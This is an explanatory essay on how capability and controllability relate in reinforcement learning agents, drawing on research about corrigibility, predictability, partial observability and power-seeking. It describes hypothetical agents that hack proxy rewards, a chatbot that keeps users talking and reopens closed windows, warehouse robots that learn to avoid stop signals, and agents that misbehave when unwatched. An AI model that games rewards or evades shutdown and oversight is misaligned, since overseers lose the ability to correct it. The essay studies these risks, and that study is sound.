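# Capability and Controllability in Reinforcement Learning Agents

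## What capability and controllability mean for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that beat human champions at Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. People who use these agents need to know whether a more capable agent is easier or harder to direct, stop and correct. Capability is how well an agent performs a specified task, or earns a specified reward, in a specified test. Controllability is how reliably people can make an agent do what they intend, including stopping or correcting it. Researchers use both words in several senses, which explains some apparent disagreements about how the two are related.

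### How reinforcement learning works

The opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes how an agent interacts with its environment. At each step, the agent senses some of the environment's current state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, and an action may lead to reward only much later. In one example, a mobile robot that collects rubbish has to decide whether to search another room or go back to its charger. A bad decision may do no harm at first but leave the robot stranded ten minutes later.

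The policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. It can be a simple lookup table, but in most current work it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training changes the parameters: the agent acts, the learning algorithm records the rewards that follow, and it shifts the parameters so that actions with better consequences become more probable. The algorithm tries to raise the expected value of the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

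Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to reach rewards sooner. Switching the agent off removes every later term from the sum. If those terms are positive, shutdown lowers the return, which is one reason so much of the literature on control is about off switches.

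For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text. The reward may come from a human rating or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and the agent sees the present state in full. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent instead receives an observation that may be incomplete or noisy. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. If it sees a door, it could be in many different places, each of which calls for a different move, and an agent that reacts only to its current view cannot tell them apart. The best policy uses the whole history of observations and actions. In principle the agent can condense that history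 into a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Calculating this exactly is infeasible for most problems, so engineers give the agent its last few observations or use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. People who supervise an agent also face partial observability, since they rarely see everything it does.

The designer also has to write the reward. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the measurable substitute on which the agent trains. Suppose an office manager wants the rubbish robot to keep the floors clean. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so the robot earns a point for every item it drops into its bin. At first, the robot earns points by making the floors cleaner. Then it learns to tip out the bin and collect the same items again, which earns it more points than before but leaves the floors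 dirtier. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward.

### Capability and the ways to vary it

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) uses "capability" instead of "intelligence", which has no agreed definition, and defines it as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. How capable an agent appears therefore depends on the test. The robot that empties its own bin is very capable if the test counts items, but poor at its job if the test is a clean floor. When an experimenter reports that a more capable agent behaved worse, the proxy score may have risen while the true score fell, so readers need to know which score the experimenter called capability.

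Experimenters usually study the effect of capability by making weaker and stronger versions of the same agent. They can train it for longer or enlarge its network, which lets it represent a more complicated policy. They can also change the precision of its actions. A simulated car that sets its steering to the nearest degree follows a bend more closely than one that can only turn its wheel in steps of ten degrees. Random errors in choosing actions also make an agent weaker. Under one common rule that Murphy describes, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(estimated reward/τ), where τ is called the temperature. With τ = 1, an agent that rates two actions at 6 and 4 takes the higher-rated one 88% of the time, but if it rates them at 5.1 and 4.9, it does so only 55% of the time. A lower temperature makes it choose the higher-rated action more often. Experimenters can also improve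 the agent's observations, for example by removing sensor noise. In language models, they can vary the reasoning length, which is how much text the model writes before it answers.

Different ways of increasing an agent's capability have different effects. A better sensor changes the information the agent has, and a larger network changes what it can do with that information. Longer training adds skill, but it also gives the algorithm more time to find flaws in the proxy reward. If agents with more training turn out harder to control, the cause could be either the added skill or the extra time to find those flaws.

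### Controllability: steerability and deference

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the problem of controlling AI and illustrates the range with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

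Controllability concerns what people intend, so the car that halts in fast traffic falls short of it even though it followed the order literally. The car at the gym falls short because the passenger has no say. It may well be doing the passenger good, but that kind of good behaviour is not evidence of controllability.

Steerability is the part of controllability that concerns how far an instruction, preference setting or changed reward shifts behaviour as intended. Hoscilowicz separates steering during training, such as by further reinforcement learning, from steering in use, such as through the wording of a prompt. He also separates authorised steering by builders and users from unauthorised steering by attackers, because a system that responds to everybody is hard for its owner to rely on. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines a steerable agent as one that both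 responds to instructions and exposes the points at which a person might want to choose. A coding agent that would obey any instruction about the layout of a database still gives its user little control if it settles the layout without showing that there was a choice.

Reinforcement learning has a standard device for taking commands, the goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal g along with the state. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, define a quantity for such policies that they call goal sensitivity. Write J(g | h) for how well the agent does at reaching g when its command was h. Goal sensitivity is then the average of

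J(g | g) − J(g | h)

over all goals g and all commands h. It is zero if the agent ignores its commands. It is also zero in an environment where no action makes any difference, and it is low for an agent that heads for every commanded goal but seldom arrives. So a measure of steerability based on outcomes has capability built into it. If a study finds that the two rise together on such a measure, part of the relationship may come from the arithmetic. A fairer comparison would record which goal the agent was heading for, whether or not it got there.

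Deference is the part of controllability that concerns correction: whether the agent lets a human decide, stop it or change it. An older and broader term is corrigibility. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it even when it builds new systems. For the single case of shutdown, Carey and Everitt turn this into three conditions, with H = 0 for a human request to shut down and S = 0 for the shutdown itself:

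- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for shutdown, the agent shuts down with certainty. The "do" means that the request is imposed from outside, so the condition also covers requests that the agent's own conduct would have prevented. A weaker version, in which no actual request goes unheeded, would let through an agent that made sure nobody ever asked.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it.
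- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the human's expected utility at or above a neutral level of zero. Without this condition an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might undermine vigilance by shaping the conversation so that the person never wants to leave, or disobey by opening a new window after the person has closed the old one. Carey and Everitt stress that their combined property belongs to the agent and the human jointly, so a wary engineer might be able to control the same chatbot that a lonely teenager could not.

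*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines controllability more narrowly, as how far people can constrain an agent's current behaviour to pass a given set of tests. It treats "teachability" as a separate property, meaning a self-modifying agent's ability to take in corrective information after it has changed itself. An agent that passes every test today could be unable to learn from a correction tomorrow, even if it never resists one. That would be a failure of deference in the broad sense, because people could no longer change the agent.

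A machine can also be steerable but not deferential, or the reverse. For example, one robot might carry out every errand exactly as ordered but still disable its off switch, while another might stop as soon as anyone asks but confuse half its errands.

### Other meanings of "control"

Predictability is how little an agent's course of action varies. Some researchers call this the agent's "control" and measure it by entropy, a number that grows as the possible courses of action become more varied. People find predictable machines easier to supervise, but predictability is different from controllability. A robot that drives the same lap all day and ignores its stop button is predictable but out of control. A robot that wanders at random is still controllable if it stops when told to.

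An agent's power over its environment is another distinct property. Its best-known measure is empowerment, which Modirshanechi and colleagues describe as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and future states, or roughly how much the agent's choices can determine what happens next. A robot with a master key has more empowerment than one in a locked cupboard. The key doesn't determine whether the robot comes back when its owner calls, but a robot that doesn't come back could do more harm with the key than without it.

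In control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. A linear system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, with n state variables and input u, is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. This is a yes-or-no property, and it concerns only whether suitable inputs exist. A language model might be controllable in this sense if, for any desired output, some string of characters could produce it, but that would not help users who didn't know the string. Murphy notes that control theorists call the agent the "controller" and its environment the "plant", whereas in questions of human control the agent is the thing to be controlled. Chong, a control engineer whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes the problem as one of controlling controllers.

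### Three senses of independence

The question of whether capability and controllability can vary independently combines three questions. The coexistence question is whether all four combinations of high and low capability and controllability can exist. The correlation question is how the two properties move together across agents trained in the usual ways. The separability question is whether an intervention can change one property without changing the other. Hoscilowicz frames two hypotheses close to the first two questions. His "compatibility claim", that high capability does not imply low steerability, is about coexistence. His "control collapse", in which methods of steering stop working as capability grows, is about correlation. The orthogonality thesis, a philosophical claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, is closest to the coexistence question.

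A hypothetical warehouse shows how capability and controllability can differ. Its robots earn reward for each parcel they deliver, and a supervisor can halt them by radio, but the signal is weak behind the tallest shelves. Being halted reduces the number of parcels a robot delivers, so robots with more training favour routes where the signal does not reach them.

| Robot | Parcels per hour when not halted | Stop signals that work, out of 100 |
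|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of training | 20 | 95 |
| 50 hours of training | 40 | 80 |
| 200 hours of training | 60 | 50 |
| Programmed by hand, on rails with a power switch | 60 | 100 |
| 10 hours of training, faulty receiver | 20 | 10 |
| 200 hours of training, then a penalty for missed signals | 30 | 95 |
| 200 hours of training, then a second transmitter | 59 | 95 |

The table includes all four combinations of capability and controllability, so the two can coexist. Across the three robots with ordinary training, the correlation between them is strongly negative, and a buyer who looked only at those robots would conclude that speed reduces control. Whether the two can be separated depends on the intervention. The penalty restores control but halves output because the robot now takes long detours around the shelves, while the second transmitter restores control with almost no loss of output.

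Evidence on one question therefore does little to settle the others. The robot on rails proves that a machine can be both fast and obedient, but it doesn't show how to make a fast, disobedient one obey. The negative correlation was found with one reward in one building, and it could disappear in a warehouse with better reception. One successful intervention is enough to show that separation is possible, while a failed one, like the penalty, shows only that this method did not achieve it. Even after a successful intervention, the robot might find a new blind spot with another 200 hours of training, so a claim of separability needs to state how much further training the fix has survived.

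## Measuring control in a grid world, and what limited sight does to it

Testing whether capability and control rise together requires a measure of each. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposes measures of capability, generality and control, and defines them for an agent in a small grid world. They use "control" to mean predictability, and nobody in the grid gives the agent orders or tries to stop it. The work is a position paper that describes the scores a few imaginary agents should get, but reports no experiment.

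### Scoring an agent in the grid

The world is a rectangular grid, and at each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. One cell holds the goal. Reaching it earns a reward and ends the episode. Other cells may be pits, and an agent that enters a pit stays there until time runs out. Each arrangement of agent, goal and pits is a separate environment, and the experimenter draws many of them at random.

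Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure the difficulty of an environment as one minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal in time. An environment that the random agent solves three times out of ten has a difficulty of 0.7. Plotting another agent's success rate against difficulty gives that agent's characteristic curve. The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that scores people by how hard a question they can answer.

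Capability is the area under the curve. This has an advantage over an average score, which depends on how many hard tasks the tester includes. Adding a thousand environments that the agent cannot solve lowers its average towards zero, but doesn't change the area if the agent already failed at that level of difficulty.

Generality is the steepness of the curve. Suppose one agent solves every environment up to a difficulty of 0.5 and none beyond it, while another solves only those with the goal in the upper half of the grid, which make up half of the environments at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 0.5. The first agent is general because it solves everything that is easy enough, and its curve drops straight down at 0.5. The second is a specialist, and its curve is flat because it fails half of the environments at every difficulty, even the easiest.

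By definition, the random walker succeeds with probability 1 − h at difficulty h. If the grid offers environments of every difficulty, the walker's curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0, and the area under it is 0.5. This capability score equals the specialist's and is half that of a perfect agent, although Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect a random walker to have low capability. A score on this scale is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with 0.5.

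Control in a single environment is

c(π, µ) = H_max − H(µ, π)

where π is the agent's policy, µ is the environment, H is the entropy of the states that the agent is expected to visit, and H_max is the highest entropy possible. An agent's overall control is the average of c over the environments in which it succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The experimenter chooses δ, the failure rate to tolerate. If δ is 0.05, only environments that the agent solves at least 95% of the time count.

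### Two agents on a 5 by 5 grid

In a 5 by 5 grid, entropy is highest when an agent divides its time equally among all 25 cells, which gives log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. Suppose the goal is four moves away and the agent can see it. The agent walks straight there and spends equal time in each of five cells, counting the first and the last. Its entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so control is 4.64 − 2.32 = 2.32 bits.

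Suppose another agent can see the goal only from a neighbouring cell. It has to search, and spends equal time in each of fifteen cells. The entropy is log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits and control is only 0.74. Both agents reach the goal every time, so their success rates are equal, but limited sight has cut the control score by two thirds. Burden and Hernández-Orallo note in a footnote that an agent with perfect sight will have much greater control than one that has to explore.

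The formula doesn't always track predictability, however. Suppose the searching agent always sweeps the same fifteen cells in the same order. Anyone who has watched it once can predict every move, but its control is still 0.74, because the formula depends on how widely the agent spreads its time, not on the order of its visits. Conversely, an agent that moves at random among five cells before it stumbles on the goal has a control of about 2 or more, although nobody could guess its next move. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) uses a measure that handles both cases better, the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the agent's next state given the states before it. It is zero for the fixed sweep and high for the random movement.

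Control also depends on the size of the grid. The same five-cell walk on a 10 by 10 grid scores 6.64 − 2.32 = 4.32, nearly double its score on the smaller grid. Burden and Hernández-Orallo note that the maximum entropy grows as problems get harder, and suggest that adjusting control for difficulty may be more appropriate.

### Whether more control means less risk

In the grid world, risk is the probability that the agent falls into a pit. Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more control lowers this risk. They reason that an agent with more control has lower entropy in the environments where it succeeds, so it strays less often from the successful path and is less likely to step into a pit.

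An agent that falls into a pit cannot succeed. An environment counts towards control only if the agent succeeds there with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so the risk of falling into a pit there is already at most δ. With δ at 0.05, an agent with a control of 0.74 and an agent with a control of 2.32 both fall into pits no more than 5% of the time in the environments that count. Greater control can therefore lower the risk in those environments by at most 5 percentage points, and it may not lower it at all. A direct path could run along the edge of a pit, where one slip is fatal, while a wide search could cross a part of the grid that has no pits.

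Most of an agent's risk may therefore lie in environments that its control score leaves out. Suppose two agents each succeed every time in 60% of environments. The first walks straight to the goal in these, with a control score of 2.32, but walks straight into a pit in the other 40%, so its overall risk is 40%. The second searches widely, with a control score of 0.74, and wanders until time runs out in the environments it cannot solve. It never touches a pit, so its overall risk is zero despite its lower control.

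The claim would still fail if every environment were counted, because an agent that gets stuck is very predictable and so scores high on control. For example, an agent that spends one step at its starting point and the next nineteen in a pit has an entropy of 0.29 bits, which gives it a control of 4.36, close to the maximum.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo give a more cautious version in their general discussion, where they say that deliberate action reduces risk when the system's goals fit people's safety standards. That is plausible, but the reduction then comes mostly from the goals fitting those standards. They also point out that people cannot fully predict an agent more capable than themselves, which they call Vingean uncertainty. Entropy doesn't capture this kind of unpredictability. A chess program that always gives the same reply to the same position has no entropy in its choice of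 move, but an amateur still could not predict the move.

### The correlation between capability and control

Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect control to correlate well with capability in many cases, though they say the grid also allows agents with a lot of one and little of the other. They leave the question of how strongly the two correlate for future work.

Any such correlation would depend partly on how control is averaged. Each agent's score covers only the environments it nearly always solves, so that set changes as the agent improves. For example, an agent might at first succeed only when the goal is in plain view, with a control of 2.32. With more training, it might also learn to solve an equal number of harder environments by searching fifteen cells, with a control of 0.74 in each. Its average control would fall to 1.53 as its capability rose, even though it behaved exactly as before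 in the environments it could already solve.

Of these authors' papers, *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) comes closest to measuring the correlation. Its experiments use SafeLife, a collection of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent has to build living cells on marked squares and then leave through an exit. The board also contains green cells that the designer would like the agent to leave alone, but the reward does not depend on them. A side-effect score compares the later state of the green cells with what would have happened without the agent. It is 0 if the agent disturbs none of them and 1 if it destroys them all.

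The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms for 5, 10 and 30 million steps each. Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn to estimate the value of each action, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself in small steps. They tested each agent, and one that acted at random, on 13,000 episodes. They did not calculate the 2020 measure of control. The closest substitute they recorded is the exploration rate, which is how much of the board the agent visited. An agent that explores more spreads its visits over more cells, so it would usually have less control by the 2020 measure.

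| Agent | Levels passed | Average reward (maximum 1) | Exploration rate | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.069 | 0.229 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.110 | 0.268 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.121 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.130 | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.148 | 0.243 |
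| Random | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.688 |

Across the six trained agents, these averages give a correlation of about +0.8 between reward and exploration, which suggests that more capable agents are less predictable. Including the random agent changes the correlation to about −0.3, which suggests the reverse. Seven averages from two algorithms and a random baseline are too few to show which is right. The exploration rate also covers every episode, including failures. The DQN agent with the least training explores little, but it passes only 4% of levels, and some of its low exploration may come from getting stuck. The 2020 measure would exclude most of those episodes.

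The results partly support the claim about control and risk. For PPO, side effects increased with exploration. For the two DQN agents with less training, side effects rose at first and then fell to zero at high exploration rates. However, Burden and colleagues warn that high exploration was possible mainly on unusual boards, such as small ones with no green cells to damage. More training raised the DQN agents' reward by more than 80% but made their side effects slightly worse. PPO caused the most damage in episodes with middling rewards and very little in those with the maximum reward. The researchers suggest that the agent does the most harm when it has only partly learned what to do.

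Burden et al. (2022) followed up that suggestion in *How Sure to Be Safe?* and found that the size of side effects depended on the difficulty of the task. They then added a monitor to existing agents that switched to a safety policy whenever the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. With the monitor, the agents could achieve better combinations of performance and safety than they did alone. This is a useful result about side effects, but how capability correlates with the 2020 measure of control is still an open question.

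### How an agent's observations limit steering

In SafeLife, the agents could see the whole board. Limited sight affects an agent's predictability and also restricts how far people can steer it. Suppose a hotel robot is ordered to turn left at the kitchen and right at the laundry, but the two doors look identical to its camera. If it chooses its action from only the current image and the order, it has the same information at both doors, so its probability of turning left must be the same at both. If it meets the two doors equally often, it will turn the correct way half the time whatever that probability is, and a clearer order or a larger network will not help.

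Usually an agent's observations differ somewhat from one state to another. Let Ω(o | s) be the probability of observation o in state s, and let π(a | o, g) be the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o under command g. The probability of that action in state s is then

P(a | s, g) = Σₒ Ω(o | s) π(a | o, g)

For any two states and the same command,

|P(a | s₁, g) − P(a | s₂, g)| ≤ ½ Σₒ |Ω(o | s₁) − Ω(o | s₂)|

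The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound holds because the difference on the left is a sum of the terms Ω(o | s₁) − Ω(o | s₂), each multiplied by the probability that the agent takes the action after observing o. The sum is largest when the agent always takes the action after observations that are more likely in s₁ and never after the others. The sum then contains only the positive terms, which add up to the total variation distance.

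Suppose now that each door has a sign, which the robot reads correctly 80% of the time and otherwise mistakes for the other room's sign. The total variation distance between its readings at the kitchen and at the laundry is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. If the robot trusts the sign, it turns left 80% of the time at the kitchen and 20% of the time at the laundry, a difference of 0.6, which is the most the bound allows. Its 80% success rate is also the best possible, however willing it is to follow orders.

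If the robot can remember three independent readings of the sign before it turns, it can go with the majority. At least two of the three are correct with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

so it succeeds 89.6% of the time. It now turns left 89.6% of the time at the kitchen and 10.4% of the time at the laundry, a difference of 0.79. With five readings, the success rate would be 94.2% and the difference 0.88. A robot that remembers only its latest reading stays at 80% and 0.6. In this case, added capability increases steerability. The gain depends on the readings being independent. If a smear on the lens causes all three errors, remembering more of them adds nothing.

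The bound is an upper limit, which an agent may not reach. A robot that reads every sign perfectly could still ignore its orders. The bound also limits unwanted behaviour. For example, a robot can save its misbehaviour for when its supervisor is away only as well as it can tell when the supervisor is away. This is one reason why better observation can do harm if the reward is flawed.

A robot with limited sight can still follow some commands. "Stop" calls for the same action in every state, so even a robot that cannot see can follow it. A supervisor who can see which door the robot has reached can also make up for its limited sight by giving a separate order at each door. But the robot has to receive the order. In the warehouse example, only half of the stop signals reached the robots with 200 hours of training. If these robots cannot tell a lost signal from no signal, pressing the button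 can raise their probability of stopping by at most 0.5.

Limited sight can also make random behaviour useful, because an agent without memory may have to give up predictability to succeed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with two states that produce the same observation but require different actions, one after the other, to reach the goal. An agent with no memory and a fixed response to each observation repeats the same action and never arrives. If it picks its actions at random, it is certain to arrive eventually. An agent with a memory could take the two actions in order and reach the goal predictably.

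### Language models in a foggy maze

An agent can have the information it needs in memory and still not use it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to navigate mazes written as text. In an early version of the experiment, fog covered most of the maze. The model could see up to three cells in each direction unless a wall blocked its view, and every cell it had seen stayed visible on the map. The researchers also gave it a record of its past positions and moves.

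GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends that were already on its map. Neither telling it to reason for longer nor showing it its own earlier reasoning fixed this. It focused on the next step from its current position and rarely considered where it had been. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned backtracking either. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time of testing, avoided the walls but still retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends.

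These were initial tests, and the researchers described what they saw without giving success rates. They suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems and that practice in mathematics and coding did not carry over to mazes. All three models date from 2025, so the tests may not reflect what newer ones can do. The models' limitation differs from that of the robot, which misread signs. The models had a map of the dead ends, so the bound on steering did not force them to go back there. Their observations were adequate, but they lacked the capability to use them. Either limitation can keep an agent from taking the shortest route when someone has told it to.

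The researchers therefore ran their main experiments, on GPT-OSS-20B, with the whole maze in view. As the mazes became larger and had more walls, the model chose the best move less often and its choices varied more between attempts. These experiments varied task difficulty for a single model, so they don't directly compare weaker and stronger agents.

Even with full sight, the model did not always follow its instructions. In one maze, it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, although it was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% took it towards the key.

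### What a general agent's choices reveal

An agent's behaviour under different commands can also show what it has learned about the world. Cifuentes proves this for agents that are good at a very wide range of goals, including agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state of their environment. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve, where δ is below one half.

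The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a lift answers its call button with an unknown probability p. The agent has two ways to meet its goal. It can press a red button first and then call the lift n times, with at most k answers. Or it can press a blue button first and then call the lift n times, with more than k answers. A capable agent favours the button that goes with the likelier outcome. When k is small, it favours blue, and when k is close to n, it favours red. By trying each value of k, an observer can find where the preference switches, and dividing that value by n gives an estimate of p. The error is at most

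√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

If p is 0.35 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.23 for n = 20 and 0.023 for n = 1,000. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more precisely an observer can recover what its policy implies about the environment. The same method works for the probability of moving between any two states.

Surprisingly, this holds under partial observability, even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes gives three reasons for caution. First, an optimal agent can move at random after its first move, so the only skill it needs is working out which bet is better. Second, the goals refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If they referred to observations instead, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Third, the goals have no time limit, and the result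 might fail if slow success counted for less.

The theorem is compatible with the limit on steering, because knowing how a building works is different from knowing where one is in it. The hotel robot could know the exact chance that each lift will arrive and still not know whether it is at the kitchen or the laundry. The theorem also assumes that the agent is already quite steerable. An observer can infer what the agent knows from its choices only because the agent pursues every goal it is given almost as well as possible. An agent with the same knowledge but its own goal would press whichever button suited that goal, so its choice would reveal little about the lift.

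## Arguments that capability and controllability are independent or opposed

An agent that knows how a building's lifts work can use that knowledge to follow orders or to pursue a goal of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. If obedience can be a final goal, an agent could be highly intelligent and obedient. Other writers argue that people lose control of an agent as it becomes more capable, either because they can no longer predict it or because most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

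### The orthogonality thesis

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) summarises the orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. The main argument for the thesis is that having a goal is different from working out how to reach it. A satnav uses the same algorithm to find the way to a hospital or a casino, and a better map improves both routes. Decision theory also separates the two, since an expected utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest average utility, but its utility function can rank outcomes in any order. Training a system to be very good at working out how to reach its goals does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or be averse to power.

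The thesis is about coexistence, not correlation or separability. An obedient superintelligence is possible under the thesis, but the thesis does not establish how likely one is, or whether anyone could make a disobedient one obey.

Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be motivated by them, so intelligence would rule out some goals. A defender can reply that intelligence here means skill at choosing means to an end, and that an agent could understand morality without caring about it, as a fraudster can understand the law. Even if the objection succeeds, an agent moved by moral truth might behave well without being controllable, because it would refuse orders it judged immoral.

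Another objection is that some goals require intelligence. A robot cannot have the goal of keeping a baby asleep if it cannot tell a baby from a cushion. The word "almost" in the thesis allows for such cases, but they matter for controllability because an agent has to understand an instruction to obey it. A very simple agent can obey "stop" but not "tidy up without waking the baby".

The thesis is also a poor guide to what training will produce. A satnav has a separate input for its destination, whereas in a neural network the same training shapes both the agent's skills and any goals it acquires. Some combinations of skills and goals may be possible in principle but hard to reach by any known training method. Tarsney uses the thesis as one premise in a longer argument about risk, but does not defend it or claim that real agents' goals will be random.

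Finally, an agent can have obedience as its goal and still not be controllable. An agent whose final goal was to carry out as many orders as possible might press its owner to give easy ones. It would obey every order, but the owner would no longer be free to choose which orders to give.

### Capability and control as a conjugate pair

Yampolskiy argues that capability and control are related like position and momentum in quantum physics, where the more precisely one is fixed, the less precisely the other can be. He traces this view to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient.

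In physics, the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum is never less than a fixed constant. The claim that capability and steerability limit each other in AI is only a metaphor unless it has a similar inequality, with a measure of each property and a bound on how high both can be at once. The claim is also false as a rule about every agent. The hotel robot followed orders more reliably when it could remember three readings of a sign, so its capability and steerability rose together.

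Yampolskiy's main concern is the extreme case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, and that partial control of other systems may sometimes be possible. He also points out that nobody has proved that the control problem is solvable for highly capable machines. The lack of a proof is a good reason not to assume success, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Even if full control of a self-improving superintelligence is impossible, control could stay high over a long range of capability before it fell.

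### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A common argument for the opposed view is that people lose control of an agent as it improves, because they become less able to predict its actions and cannot control what they cannot predict. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play those moves and would be just as strong. More generally, a more capable agent has a more accurate model of the world, so a person with a less accurate model will sometimes expect the wrong action.

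The argument about prediction is correct, but it shows only that people's predictions will sometimes be wrong. For example, a beginner can often predict that a chess master will recapture a queen. Engineers can also run a copy of an agent in a test to see what it does, even if they can't work that out themselves.

The step from prediction to control is weaker. Suppose a chess program wins 60% of its games against the members of a club, and 99% after an upgrade. Its moves are now harder for its owner to predict, but its results are easier to predict, because it still plays for checkmate and achieves it more often. The owner can also set it to play for a draw, or stop it in the middle of a game, without knowing its next move.

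The owner does lose one kind of control. If the owner had to approve every move, they could not tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder and would have to trust the program or make it play worse. This hardly matters in chess, because the moves affect nothing outside the board and the rules define winning exactly. But if a company tells an agent to raise customer satisfaction scores, the agent might do so by deleting complaints. The company could have predicted the higher scores but not the method, which causes the harm. Unpredictable actions therefore threaten control when they have side effects or when the stated goal differs from the intended one. Theorems about proxy rewards formalize this difference.

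### Retargetability and the larger set of outcomes

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) give a mathematical argument for a more specific conflict, faced by designers who steer an agent by changing its reward function and also want to be able to switch it off. The argument builds on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they co-wrote. The earlier paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. These symmetries occur in many environments where the agent can be shut down.

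Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the earlier paper's formula for the power of an agent in state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest return the agent could get from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that is permanently switched off receives the same reward forever, so the formula gives the average of one such reward, 0.5. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there gets the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75, so by this measure it has more power than the agent that is off.

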